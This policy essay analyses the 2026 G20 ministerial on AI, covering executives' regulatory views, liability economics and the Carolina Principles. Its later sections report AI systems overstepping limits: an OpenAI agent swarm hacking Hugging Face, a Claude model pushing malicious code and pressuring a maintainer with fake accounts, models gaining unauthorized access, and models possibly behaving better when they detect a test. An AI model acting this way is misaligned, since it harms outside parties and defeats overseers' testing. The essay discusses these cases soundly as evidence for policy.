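Altman told the ministers that AI might concentrate wealth, according to Sina. He said that OpenAI did not want to be the only company or to "suck up all value". His reason, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), was that this would be bad for global stability. Later in September, he named the concentration of power and a loss of control over AI as its two main dangers (Revell, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, 2026).

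Altman may well be sincere, but OpenAI's wishes don't determine who gets the money. In a market, much of it goes to the owners of what is scarce, currently advanced chips, powered data centers and the best models. Gizmodo made this objection to Huang in 2025, arguing that every change he described would depend on Nvidia because it makes the chips. Stock prices are consistent with this objection. Furman calculates that about 40% of the rise in American stock market value since ChatGPT appeared in 2022 came from seven companies. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-held shares, and most people in other G20 countries own no shares in these companies.

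There is a good historical argument that AI's gains could be widely shared instead. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. AI could follow the same pattern if many developers compete and chips become plentiful. Altman predicted "the greatest boom in entrepreneurship", and Zuckerberg also expects starting a company to become much cheaper, so that more small businesses survive. Both forecasts require access to AI to stay cheap, which is one reason the supply of compute and open-weight models matters for more than national independence.

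Low prices help people as consumers, but most people get most of their income from work. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then makes it 25% larger, the middle of Musk's range. If workers still receive 60%, their income rises to 75. If their share falls to 45% because AI does much of their work, they receive about 56, less than before. Their income falls whenever their share drops below 48%. Zuckerberg made a related point when he told the ministers that AI would cause many problems if people used it mainly to replace work they could already do rather than to invent new things.

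The gains may be just as uneven between countries. A country that rents its AI from an American company gets the benefits of using it, but the company's profits arise mainly abroad. If local workers lose their jobs, their government has to support them but cannot easily tax those profits. Altman's advice that countries can rent AI is sound as a way to get access, but it does not address how governments would fund that support.

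### The AI Prosperity Objectives

The ministers responded to these worries in the G20 AI Prosperity Objectives, a separate text from the Carolina Principles. It sets out nine voluntary objectives, nearly all about skills. Members will seek to develop AI courses and credentials, add AI to science education, train teachers, invest in apprenticeships, and give research students access to powerful computers. For people already in work, they will promote retraining, including training that employers pay for. The eighth objective is to encourage members to share information about how AI is changing occupations, and the ninth is to encourage employers to communicate clearly about their use of AI.

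Some of this is likely to help. The seventh objective supports training programs for people early in their careers that "may be tied to hiring commitments upon completion". Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials in the United States and found that programs that train low-wage workers for particular industries, in close contact with employers, raised earnings by more than 10%. General retraining for laid-off workers has had much less consistent results. Both kinds of training work only if there are jobs to move into, so they would help more if Huang is right about purpose than if Musk is right about digital work.

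Companies, universities and research institutions can support the Objectives by signing the AI Prosperity Compact, a one-page form. The signatory "pledges to put workers at the heart of this AI-driven transformation" and will invest in training "on a voluntary basis", according to the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). The form sets no amount of money, number of trainees or deadline, so a company could keep its pledge by paying for one short course, even if it laid off a thousand people. The form's closest reference to layoffs is the phrase "evolving labor demands".

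The Objectives contain nothing on income support for people who lose their jobs, such as longer unemployment benefits or insurance that covers part of the difference when a new job pays less. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (Boak, 2026), a June interview with Huang, described public fears that AI would lead to layoffs of workers without a safety net. A laid-off worker still has to pay rent while taking a course in AI skills, and a 58-year-old who loses a call center job may never earn as much again.

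Taxation and ownership are missing too. Altman proposed a far more ambitious plan in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large American companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares into a fund, landowners would pay a similar tax, and every adult citizen would receive part of the fund. Huang was skeptical in the interview with Boak about what government ownership of AI companies would achieve. Serious objections to Altman's plan include that private companies are difficult to value and that people outside the United States would receive nothing.

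The omissions are partly due to which ministers attended. Commerce and technology ministers rarely control taxes or benefits, and a text that needed everyone's consent was unlikely to include either. But the G20 can deal with taxation when its members want to, as in 2021, when its leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. In January 2026, after American objections, the countries in that agreement exempted US-based multinationals from its main rules, so those rules don't apply to most of the companies that spoke in Chapel Hill.

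## Whether to regulate harms that have not happened

Few people have lost their jobs to AI so far, but the ministers agreed to prepare for job losses by promoting training. Jensen Huang advised them to wait on other dangers. Governments should "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", he told reporters after his talk with Lutnick, according to The Star. Actual harm is harm that someone can show has occurred, such as a hacker's theft of a company's data, while hypothetical harm has only been predicted.

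Sam Altman spoke to the ministers a few hours later and was less willing to wait. "Worry is warranted. Worry is how we anticipate problems," he said, as Hürriyet Daily News reported.

### Huang's argument against early rules

Huang made his case in a few remarks, some to the ministers and some to reporters. Put in order, they give this argument:

1. AI is still in its "formative stages".
2. Rules written now for hypothetical harm will miss the harms that actually occur.
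3. Talking about AI with fear delays its adoption, and the worst outcome for a country is to be left behind.
4. Companies must make their own products safe.
5. So governments should regulate only actual harm.

Huang does not state the second step in the published accounts, but his argument depends on it, because being new is not by itself a reason to leave a technology unregulated. Governments, for example, require trials of every new medicine before anyone can sell it.

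The history of European AI law supports the second step. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and did not fit this scheme, because one model could do all of those things. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing the act in 2024. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is a more extreme case. It required someone to walk ahead of a steam-powered road vehicle with a red flag, and what remained of the law still slowed the first motorists 30 years later.

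But some early rules don't depend on a correct forecast. A company can report serious incidents, guard its models against theft and let outsiders test them even if no one knows what will go wrong. The second step, though a good argument against detailed rules for particular imagined harms, is a much weaker one against requirements like these.

A government that begins writing a rule only after a harm occurs might not finish it until several generations of models later. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to adoption, while AI developers replace their best models every few months. A United Nations panel had recently warned that AI was already developing faster than government policy, according to Rozen and Whittington.

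The end of a technology's formative stages is hard to identify. When Argentina held the G20 presidency in 2018, technology trade groups asked members to avoid "speculative regulation" that did not target demonstrated harms, MeriTalk reported. ChatGPT was released four years later. The industry may have been right both times, but Huang did not tell the ministers how to recognize when it was time for rules.

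The third step has some support, because public fear can hold a technology back for decades. Huang warned that countries would suffer if their leaders spoke about AI with fear and uncertainty, according to Noovo Info. But accidents probably frighten people more than speeches do. Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan. A serious AI accident would probably lead to harsher restrictions than any government is considering now. According to *OpenAI執行長阿特曼，出席G20創新部長會議* (陳, 2026), a commentary from Taiwan, Altman warned the ministers that a failure to deal with cyber and biological risks could itself hold AI back.

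Few would dispute the duty Huang described in the fourth step. Companies know their products best and can fix them fastest. But whether they will spend enough on safety depends largely on who pays when something goes wrong. Britain's science minister, Chris McDonald, told AFP after hearing the executives that people who run companies do not have the same responsibilities as people who run countries. Nvidia, Huang's company, mostly makes chips, so the duty would fall mainly on its customers.

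### Altman's reasons for worrying

Altman was worried about the next models. Just before he addressed the ministers, he told Axios that these models were "going to be sobering for everybody". He said models were becoming superhuman in many capabilities and "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected OpenAI's future releases to depend on its progress in safety and alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend.

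Huang and Altman both start from the fact that the technology is immature. Huang concludes that governments know too little to write good rules, while Altman thinks everyone knows too little to go ahead without caution. Both could be right, because a government that doesn't know which harm a new model will cause may still want someone to examine it before millions of people use it.

During testing that summer, a swarm of agents from Altman's own company, OpenAI, went out of control and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Agents are programs that act with little human supervision. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the incident. Altman told Axios that people should not project "all sorts of things" onto that one incident, and that the speed of progress was the better reason for care.

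Altman does not seem to have asked the ministers for any specific rule, and the reports from AFP, Axios and Gizmodo contain no such request. The closest he came, in Gizmodo's report, was saying that OpenAI wanted "sufficient constraints on our system to avoid catastrophic risks", which describes what the company would do rather than what governments should require. 陳 writes that Altman favored mandatory standards for the most dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or breaking into networks without human help. This is weak evidence, because the commentary is the only source for the claim, doesn't quote Altman, and mixes his remarks with its own analysis.

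Altman was more specific outside the meeting. He told Axios that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important, and that he had once expected Congress to set a "basic framework" for advanced AI. By mid-July Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had each published a plan for regulating AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three plans included independent testing and an American-led body but differed over Washington's role. On 14 September, according to Revell, Altman welcomed a federal safety framework.

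Altman was vaguer with the ministers than with the public, possibly because of the setting. His interviewer belonged to an administration that was asking those ministers to avoid new AI rules and had just finished reviewing OpenAI's next model.

### How far apart they are

News organizations differed on how much the two men disagreed. CNA put the disagreement in its headline, *Tech bosses press G20 to build data centers, but split on risk* (2026). A Bloomberg report in The Star listed Altman with Huang and Elon Musk among executives who supported a "hands-off regulatory approach".

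Altman and Huang agree that countries should adopt AI quickly and that companies are responsible for the safety of what they sell. Altman also dislikes alarmism, and told Lutnick that OpenAI wanted to avoid both "blind optimism" and "doomerism". They disagree about whether it is useful to talk about dangers in advance. Huang thinks such talk does harm by discouraging countries from adopting AI, while Altman thinks it is how people prepare.

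In an interview with Politico a month later, Altman distinguished more clearly between the harms the world should accept and those it should not. He said it should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He would not severely restrict access to AI in order to prevent every scam and major hack, because he expected people to do far more good than bad with it. But he said the world should not accept catastrophic risk.

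Altman is close to Huang on ordinary misuse, and they disagree about a small number of very large harms. The disagreement still matters a good deal, because Altman advises accepting "bounded risks", ones that people understand, and somebody has to find out whether a risk is bounded before the harm occurs. That means testing models in advance, or something similar, which a policy of responding only to actual harm would not require.

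A rule about models would bind OpenAI directly but would affect Nvidia mainly by slowing chip sales. It could also help OpenAI. Axios notes that critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of supporting regulation that smaller competitors would struggle to comply with. This is a reason to examine the details of any rule they propose, but the companies' motives don't affect whether the danger is real.

### What the other executives asked for

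Musk's view was closest to Huang's. Under Musk's "default legal" principle, people may use a new technology until a government has a reason to stop them. iNews24, a Korean news site, reported that he wanted governments to regulate once problems arise. He acknowledged that the European Union's tendency to do the opposite would only slow the technology down, not stop it, according to 金融界. The contrast is less sharp for AI than he suggested, because the EU's AI Act bans a short list of uses, places duties on some others, and leaves most AI products alone.

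Hassabis asked the officials to set up tests for AI systems, the only specific request for a safety measure in the published reports. If governments required companies to pass such tests before releasing a model, the requirement would be precautionary, meaning that it would apply before any harm had occurred. Reuters does not say whether Hassabis wanted the tests to be compulsory.

Mark Zuckerberg's request that countries not restrict open-weight models is the hardest to reconcile with waiting for actual harm before regulating. A developer can switch off a dangerous closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight one, so a rule made after the first harm would protect people only from later models. Zuckerberg makes the serious counterargument that spreading the technology widely acts as a check on those who would otherwise control it, and 金融界 lists checks and balances among the main themes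 of the talk. His argument also concerns a hypothetical harm, since nobody has yet used a monopoly on AI to dominate everyone else.

Alex Karp of Palantir was more concerned with who would advise governments on regulation than with when to regulate. He told the ministers to persuade their countries' leading technologists to come home from the United States, "sit next to you" and explain what the rules should look like, IANS (2026) reported. Palantir sells software to governments and would benefit if officials bought more of it. But his advice addresses a weakness of early regulation, since officials often know much less about a product than its maker does.

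### Liability and the limits of a company's wealth

The economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making companies careful in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability makes companies pay for harm after it occurs, while safety rules apply beforehand. Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose a test costs $1 million and removes a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The test prevents $5 million of harm on average, so a company that would have to pay for the harm will run the test even if no rule requires it.

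Shavell identified four considerations that decide whether liability or rules work better. Two usually favor liability. Companies often understand their risks better than regulators do, and courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check everyone. The other two favor rules. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, and it may never face a lawsuit, because victims can't tell who harmed them or because the harm is spread thinly over many people.

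For a single danger, the incentive is

what the company expects to pay = chance of the harm × chance that victims win in court × the harm or the company's wealth, whichever is smaller

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company cannot pay more than it has, so even if victims are sure to win, it expects to pay only 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. This gives it too little reason to be careful. A safeguard that halved that chance would be worth $5 billion to society but only $500 million to the company, so the company would not buy it for $2 billion.

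| Harm if it occurs | Expected harm at a 1% chance | What the company expects to pay | Value to society of halving the chance | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $50 billion | $500 million |

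For harms of up to $100 billion, liability gives the company the right incentive to prevent them. Beyond that, the company's incentive stays the same even as the danger to society grows. The chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens the incentive to prevent harms of any size. If victims of a computer attack could identify the model behind it only one time in four, the company would expect to pay a quarter of the amounts in the table.

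Real companies can differ from this example. Nvidia is worth trillions of dollars, but much of a technology company's value comes from expected future profits, which would shrink quickly after a disaster. Executives also care about their reputations, freedom and survival, which the formula doesn't include. But competition can push a company to take less care than it would like, because customers may go to a rival that released its model a month earlier.

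Huang's approach suits many everyday harms from AI. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about a discount. The customer had kept a screenshot, the airline could easily afford to compensate him, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. A regulator who tried to list every mistake a chatbot might make would have achieved less at greater expense. The approach suits an engineered disease badly, because no AI company could pay for a pandemic and investigators might never establish which model had helped to cause it.

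Governments can narrow the gap by requiring insurance. American nuclear operators must insure each reactor and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the fund cover about $16 billion. An insurer that stood to lose money would inspect the plant and charge more if it was dangerous. But the law also limits what operators owe beyond that sum, and legislators did not rely on liability alone for a harm that large, so the government must license every reactor before it runs.

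In a second paper from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that it is generally best to use both rules and liability, because regulators lack information and companies may escape paying for the harm they cause. He also found that the rule should then be less strict than if it were used alone, since liability gives many companies a reason to do more than the minimum. For AI, this suggests modest requirements for the models that could cause the largest harms, with courts dealing with the rest.

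Huang's advice also protects people less than liability would, because a company that will have to pay for any harm has a reason to think about hypothetical harms today. If governments write rules only after a harm occurs, and courts do not make companies pay for the first instance, the first victims have no protection. Waiting for actual harm therefore works best with strong liability, which Huang does not ask for in any of the published accounts.

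### What precaution costs

Precaution can also cause deaths by delaying technology that would have prevented them. Hassabis told the ministers that AI could cut the time needed to develop a drug from years to weeks, iNews24 reported. If that is even partly true, people die for each month that a rule delays a useful model. These deaths are hard to count because nobody can identify which patients would have lived.

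Drug regulation provides evidence on both sides. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. Later researchers disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Congress had acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

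When Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, her main concern was reports of nerve damage, and doctors had not yet discovered that the drug caused birth defects. Her refusal prevented those too. This counts against Huang's view that early rules will miss the real dangers, because a requirement to prove that a drug is safe can prevent harms that nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

Nuclear power is a better example for Huang. Germany closed nuclear plants to protect its people from an accident, but this exposed them to a more certain danger that got less attention. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced some of the lost power.

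A simple calculation shows what a review of an AI model has to achieve. Suppose that it delays the model by 30 days and halves a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, a benefit of $5 billion. The delay costs

extra value of the new model per year × 30 ÷ 365

where the extra value is what the model adds beyond the models people already have. The review is worthwhile if that value is below about $61 billion a year. If the chance of harm is only 0.1%, the limit falls to about $6 billion a year, and the review of a very useful model would do more harm than good.

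Nobody knows how likely these harms are, and reasonable people's guesses differ by far more than a factor of ten. This uncertainty is the best argument for Huang's caution about rules, but it is also a reason to find out more, and tests are one of the few ways to improve the guesses. Governments can make reviews less burdensome by limiting them to the most capable models and doing them while companies finish their own checks. The Trump administration's voluntary reviews, which can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release, may cause little delay if companies plan for them.

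The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily a country can recover from them. A country that delays a model by a month loses only that month's benefits, while one that allows a catastrophe might not get back what it lost. But this difference disappears if a temporary review turns into a ban that nobody lifts, as often happens with rules that have no end date.

### The comparison with fire safety

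Altman compared worry about AI with the fire standards that followed the destruction of large cities, according to Noovo Info. The comparison is a strange choice for an argument about foresight, because those standards were a response to harm that had already happened.

Londoners had worried about fire for a long time, but it took a disaster to make them pay for safer houses. In 1661 Charles II issued a proclamation against overhanging upper floors, and in 1665 he authorized the imprisonment of builders who ignored the rules. Neither order had much effect. The Great Fire destroyed about 13,000 houses in 1666, and in 1667 Parliament required builders to use brick or stone.

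The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed about 17,000 buildings, but the rules the city adopted afterward still allowed many wooden buildings to remain. After another large fire in 1874, many insurers stopped doing business there until the city tightened its building rules and improved its fire department. The insurers acted on harm that had already cost them money, much as Shavell's theory would predict.

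This history supports Huang more than Altman intended. But a fire code applies to a new house before any fire, and the owner can't refuse to install a second exit by arguing that a fire there is hypothetical. Fire codes are precautionary rules based on actual harm elsewhere. Huang doesn't distinguish between the evidence needed for a rule and when the rule applies. A government could accept that rules need evidence of real harm and still require every developer to meet them before release.

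Learning from disaster worked for fires because they were frequent, most were small, and even the worst left other cities intact. Many AI harms will probably be similar, including scams, faulty advice and ordinary computer attacks. But waiting for a disaster would be a bad way to learn about a harm that was global or permanent.

The G20's leaders also acted after the damage was done when they created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's banks and markets, in response to the Great Recession. Mark Carney, now the Canadian prime minister, once chaired the board. Semafor reported that at the G7 summit in June, an OpenAI official described the idea of a forum where democratic countries could agree on AI standards, and said Carney had likened it to the board. If governments set up such a forum before an AI crisis, it would support Altman's case better than the history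 of fire does.

### An attack that harmed no one

The distinction between actual and hypothetical harm was already hard to apply by the time Huang spoke. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that the June export controls had covered. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

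The attack was a near miss. It took place and had a real target, so it was more than a prediction, but it did not cause actual harm if that means damage someone can show. Criminal law has punished attempts for centuries, and a person who had done the same thing could hardly have defended it as hypothetical.

A regulator who waits for actual harm would ignore near misses, and aviation shows why they deserve attention. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew near Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly avoided a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made a similar mistake in the same place, and all 92 people on board died. The American authorities then set up a confidential system for pilots to report near misses.

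The July test is limited evidence because the institute ran it with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off, which an ordinary customer could not have done. The setup was therefore partly at fault, and a rule about how testers isolate models might have prevented the attack without affecting anything the public uses.

The institute then replayed the scenario, this time telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person. The model attacked no less often. When asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. So a mistaken belief that the target was imaginary did not fully explain the attacks, and the model's answers about right and wrong were a poor guide to its behavior. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

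Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but more of their outputs also stated that they were being tested. They may have improved, or they may behave better when they detect a test. This is a problem for Hassabis's proposal, since a model could pass a safety test and act differently afterwards. Testing would still be useful, but governments would also need reports of what models do after release.

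Huang might say that the institute and Anthropic should fix their procedures and that no new law is needed. On Altman's view, the test would be a useful warning about more capable models. Ministers must decide how closely a future harm has to resemble a past one before a rule can address it. OpenAI's agents caused actual harm when they attacked Hugging Face and compromised its systems. Under a broad reading of Huang's advice, that attack was enough to justify rules on how developers everywhere contain agents. If governments read his advice narrowly, they could only make rules against a repeat of that attack, and would have to wait again for the first attack on a hospital or a power grid.

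The evidence has grown since the Chapel Hill meeting. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic said in September it had found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests, and that OpenAI's models had also hacked the Australian government. After the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, cited recent attacks by rogue models and said countries should prepare for such risks together. Anyone who accepts the broad reading of Huang's advice can now support rules on uncontrolled agents without relying on a forecast.

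### What the companies accepted in the autumn

OpenAI had begun to accept rules before the meeting. In August it backed a California law that requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and a plan for reducing catastrophic risks, and to report any loss of control of a model. It asked the state to add monitoring of models during development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The plan for catastrophic risks is precautionary, while the reporting requirement applies after a loss of control has happened.

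On 29 September, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, not just for machines far cleverer than people, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company has to take these precautions whether or not its products have hurt anyone.

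Huang could reasonably say that they fit the advice given in Chapel Hill, since the companies are taking on the responsibility without a legislature forcing them to. But Nvidia has accepted an outside auditor, who is there because a company's own word may not be enough. Altman can also claim support from the accord. But it falls well short of what Amodei wants, which is a regulator like the one for American aviation, with the power to block or reverse the release of a model.

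The accord is voluntary, so a company can leave if it finds the safeguards too expensive, and is most likely to do so when the commercial pressure to release a model is greatest. The accord also does not cover developers who never signed. Shavell's problem remains for signatories, because the accord does not make them better able to pay for a trillion-dollar harm. But it may help in court, where a judge could treat a company's failure to keep its own safety commitments as evidence of carelessness.

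Much will depend on the auditors. Financial auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they examine pay them. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts for years, and Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies only in 2002, after Enron collapsed. The minimum standards for the AI companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check those controls.

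## What the ministers agreed

The ministers in Chapel Hill promised less than the AI companies did a few weeks later. The texts the ministers adopted on 2 September have no deadlines or auditors, while the companies' accord with President Trump now has both. The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* is a four-page list of policies that governments "aim to" follow. The ministerial statement summarizes the principles and adds passages on AI in public services, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. It relies on the separate AI Prosperity Objectives for training.

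The Carolina Principles cover emerging technologies in general and never mention AI. Michael Kratsios explained this to the ministers by saying that governments should not treat each technology "as a first-of-its-kind policy problem", Rozen and Whittington reported. Most of the 24 clauses are about research and testing, and few people would object to them. For example, members aim to simplify applications for research grants, share useful results from abandoned projects, and buy new products for public services so that the makers have early customers. The clauses that matter most for the executives' requests are in the last group, on adoption.

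The Carolina Principles are non-binding, and members do not have to report what they have done to follow them. Members also have nowhere to take a complaint about the principles, whereas a country that thinks another's product rules needlessly obstruct trade can bring a case at the World Trade Organization. The ministers agreed to apply the principles flexibly, in line with each member's own laws.

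Governments can still use the wording in arguments with each other. The Trump administration has been using tariffs and other measures to press the European Union to relax its digital rules. American negotiators can now add that the EU endorsed the principles, and European negotiators can reply by quoting the passage on national sovereignty.

### Existing rules first

In clause III.1, members aim to "apply existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks to emerging technologies, where appropriate". Under this approach, the regulator that already approves medical devices would deal with an AI system that reads scans, and the financial regulator would deal with one that trades shares. The clause's reasons are that these regulators know their field, already have enforcement powers, and understand the risks in context.

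Under Clause III.2, members aim to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and to fill gaps without duplicating existing protections. A government following both clauses would therefore check whether current law deals with a problem adequately, and write a new rule only for the part it does not.

This test differs from Jensen Huang's. He wanted governments to wait for actual harm, but a gap in the law can exist before anyone is hurt. If a new model could help someone make a pathogen and no existing law required its developer to check for that, a government could call this a novel consideration today.

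Kratsios's own example, commercial drones, supports this reading. He said they needed new rules because existing aviation rules were not designed for large-scale drone delivery, according to IANS. American rules generally require the pilot of a small commercial drone to keep it in sight, which makes delivery across a city impractical without special permission. Any sensible replacement will require drones to avoid other aircraft, and it will apply before any collision has happened. Drones are an easy case, though, because the Federal Aviation Administration already exists to write the rules, while most countries have no such agency for general-purpose AI.

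Clause III.5 could also support either looser or stricter rules. Members aim to update rules that are "no longer appropriately calibrated" to the technology in use. A company could cite this to argue for removing an outdated requirement, and a safety campaigner could cite it to argue for tightening one that is too weak for a more capable model.

### The cost of delay

Clause III.6 is closest to what the executives wanted. Under it, governments aim to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors" when they evaluate a rule. An opportunity cost is what someone gives up by choosing one thing over another. If a health ministry required a year of trials for a diagnostic AI, the opportunity cost would include the earlier cancer diagnoses that patients would have received with the system.

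Officials tend to neglect such patients, so the clause corrects a real bias. But it explicitly mentions only them, and includes the patients whom a faulty system would misdiagnose under "other factors". A ministry that carefully counted both groups would satisfy the clause even if it then required the full year of trials.

### The EU's AI Act under clauses III.1 and III.2

The EU's AI Act is the kind of broad law that the American hosts were arguing against, but parts of it would probably be consistent with these clauses.

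The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering.

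Under clause III.1, a government would first turn to its existing regulators. But the same model can draft a contract, suggest a diagnosis and break into a computer network, and no single sector's regulator is responsible for all of that. A hospital regulator can check how a hospital uses the model, but it has no obvious power to inspect the developer's tests before release or to require a report when an agent escapes during training. Clause III.2 therefore permits a rule to fill this gap. The copyright requirements are harder to defend, because copyright law already applies to AI companies. The EU could answer that authors cannot enforce their rights if they don't know what a company trained on.

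The result is less clear for credit scoring, which the AI Act classes as high-risk when a lender uses AI to judge whether a person can repay. European banks already have supervisors, and lenders must already check whether borrowers can repay, so an American critic could reasonably say the act duplicates existing rules. A defender would say that bank supervision mainly protects the bank from bad loans, and that an applicant rejected by a biased system may never suspect the bias. The act still relies on sector regulators here, because financial supervisors generally enforce the new duties on banks.

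A law would clearly conflict with III.2 if it made the manufacturer of an AI medical device prove the same thing to both the medical regulator and an AI office. The EU had begun to deal with overlap and complexity before the meeting. In July it amended the AI Act and its aviation and machinery regulations, with simplification as the stated aim, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

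Much depends on the word "adequately" in III.2, since each government decides for itself whether its existing law is good enough. The EU also has a simpler defense, because III.3 favors relying on existing legal frameworks where possible and the AI Act is now one of them.

### The missing clause on new regulators

Several news organizations reported that the ministers had agreed not to create AI regulators. According to Bloomberg's report in The Star, the principles call on members to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". TechRepublic's headline was *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, and The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* said the principles urged governments not to create new AI rules or regulators.

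Neither the adopted text nor the ministerial statement has such a clause. The principles mention regulators only in III.3, where governments aim to engage closely with them and give them flexibility when existing rules do not fit neatly. MeriTalk kept closer to the wording, reporting that members would use existing sector rules where appropriate and focus new ones on what those rules can't address. A government could set up an AI regulator without contradicting either document, provided that the regulator addressed real gaps in existing rules.

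The claim originated with a White House official, who described such a promise before the meeting as an American aim (Rozen, 2026). The adopted text supports testing with industry, which the United States also wanted, but leaves out the part about regulators.

No earlier draft seems to be public, so it is unclear whether negotiators removed a clause or the official was describing an American aim that never reached the draft. Any such change seems to have come before the meeting, because Kratsios's prepared remarks for the opening day already used a phrase close to III.2, "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". He told reporters that afternoon that China had signed the principles, but didn't give them a copy. Reporters who had only officials' descriptions could easily have mistaken the American aim for the agreed result.

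A promise not to create regulators would have been awkward for the United States too. Axios reported that the administration was still debating whether to create an AI body modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organization funded by the brokerage firms it oversees. It writes and enforces rules under a federal agency's supervision. Most people would consider an AI version a new regulator, even if the government did not run it.

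### What the executives got

| Request to the ministers | Closest passage in the adopted texts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Huang: every country should build AI infrastructure | Support for "enabling infrastructure" (III.7) and, in the statement, "high performance computing" for public services | Data centers, or any amount of compute |
| Huang: regulate only actual harm | New rules only for gaps (III.2) | Any requirement that harm must occur first |
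| Altman: every country must use AI | Plans to pilot and expand AI in public services | Any target for adoption |
| Musk: new things should be legal by default | Temporary exemptions from some rules in supervised trials (II.1) | A general presumption that new products are legal |
| Musk: build more power | None | Electricity |
| Zuckerberg: do not restrict open-weight models | Promoting access to "secure and trustworthy AI models" | Open weights |
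| Hassabis: set up safety tests | Real-world testing (II.3) and "measurement science for AI" | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| Sacks: no new AI regulator | Existing sector rules first (III.1) | Any clause on new regulators |

The ministers were sympathetic in tone to the executives but agreed to few of their specific requests. In clause III.7, members aim to support "secure, accessible, trustworthy, and interoperable enabling infrastructure", which could mean a data center, a fiber-optic cable or a public database. A country could claim to follow the clause whether it builds its own computers or rents them, so the clause does not settle the disagreement between Huang and Sam Altman. The omission of data centers fits the American officials' reported wish to avoid the subject.

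A passage in the statement's supply chain section slightly favors renting. Members seek to address "unnecessary data localization mandates", laws that require companies to keep data inside a country. Such laws often force a foreign cloud company to build locally or its customers to use a local provider. With fewer of them, a hospital in one country could more easily use computers in another. But the ministers also supported stronger domestic technological capabilities, and any government can argue that its own localization law is necessary.

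Neither the principles nor the statement mentions Altman's worry about catastrophic risk. The principles do not use the word "safety", and the statement uses it once, in a passage about comparing product test data between trading partners. The ministers did write of secure and trustworthy AI, and of "protecting our peoples from risks". They also acknowledged the G20 AI Principles of 2019, under which AI systems should be robust, secure and safe. An official could cite these phrases to argue for safety tests, but they would give the argument little support.

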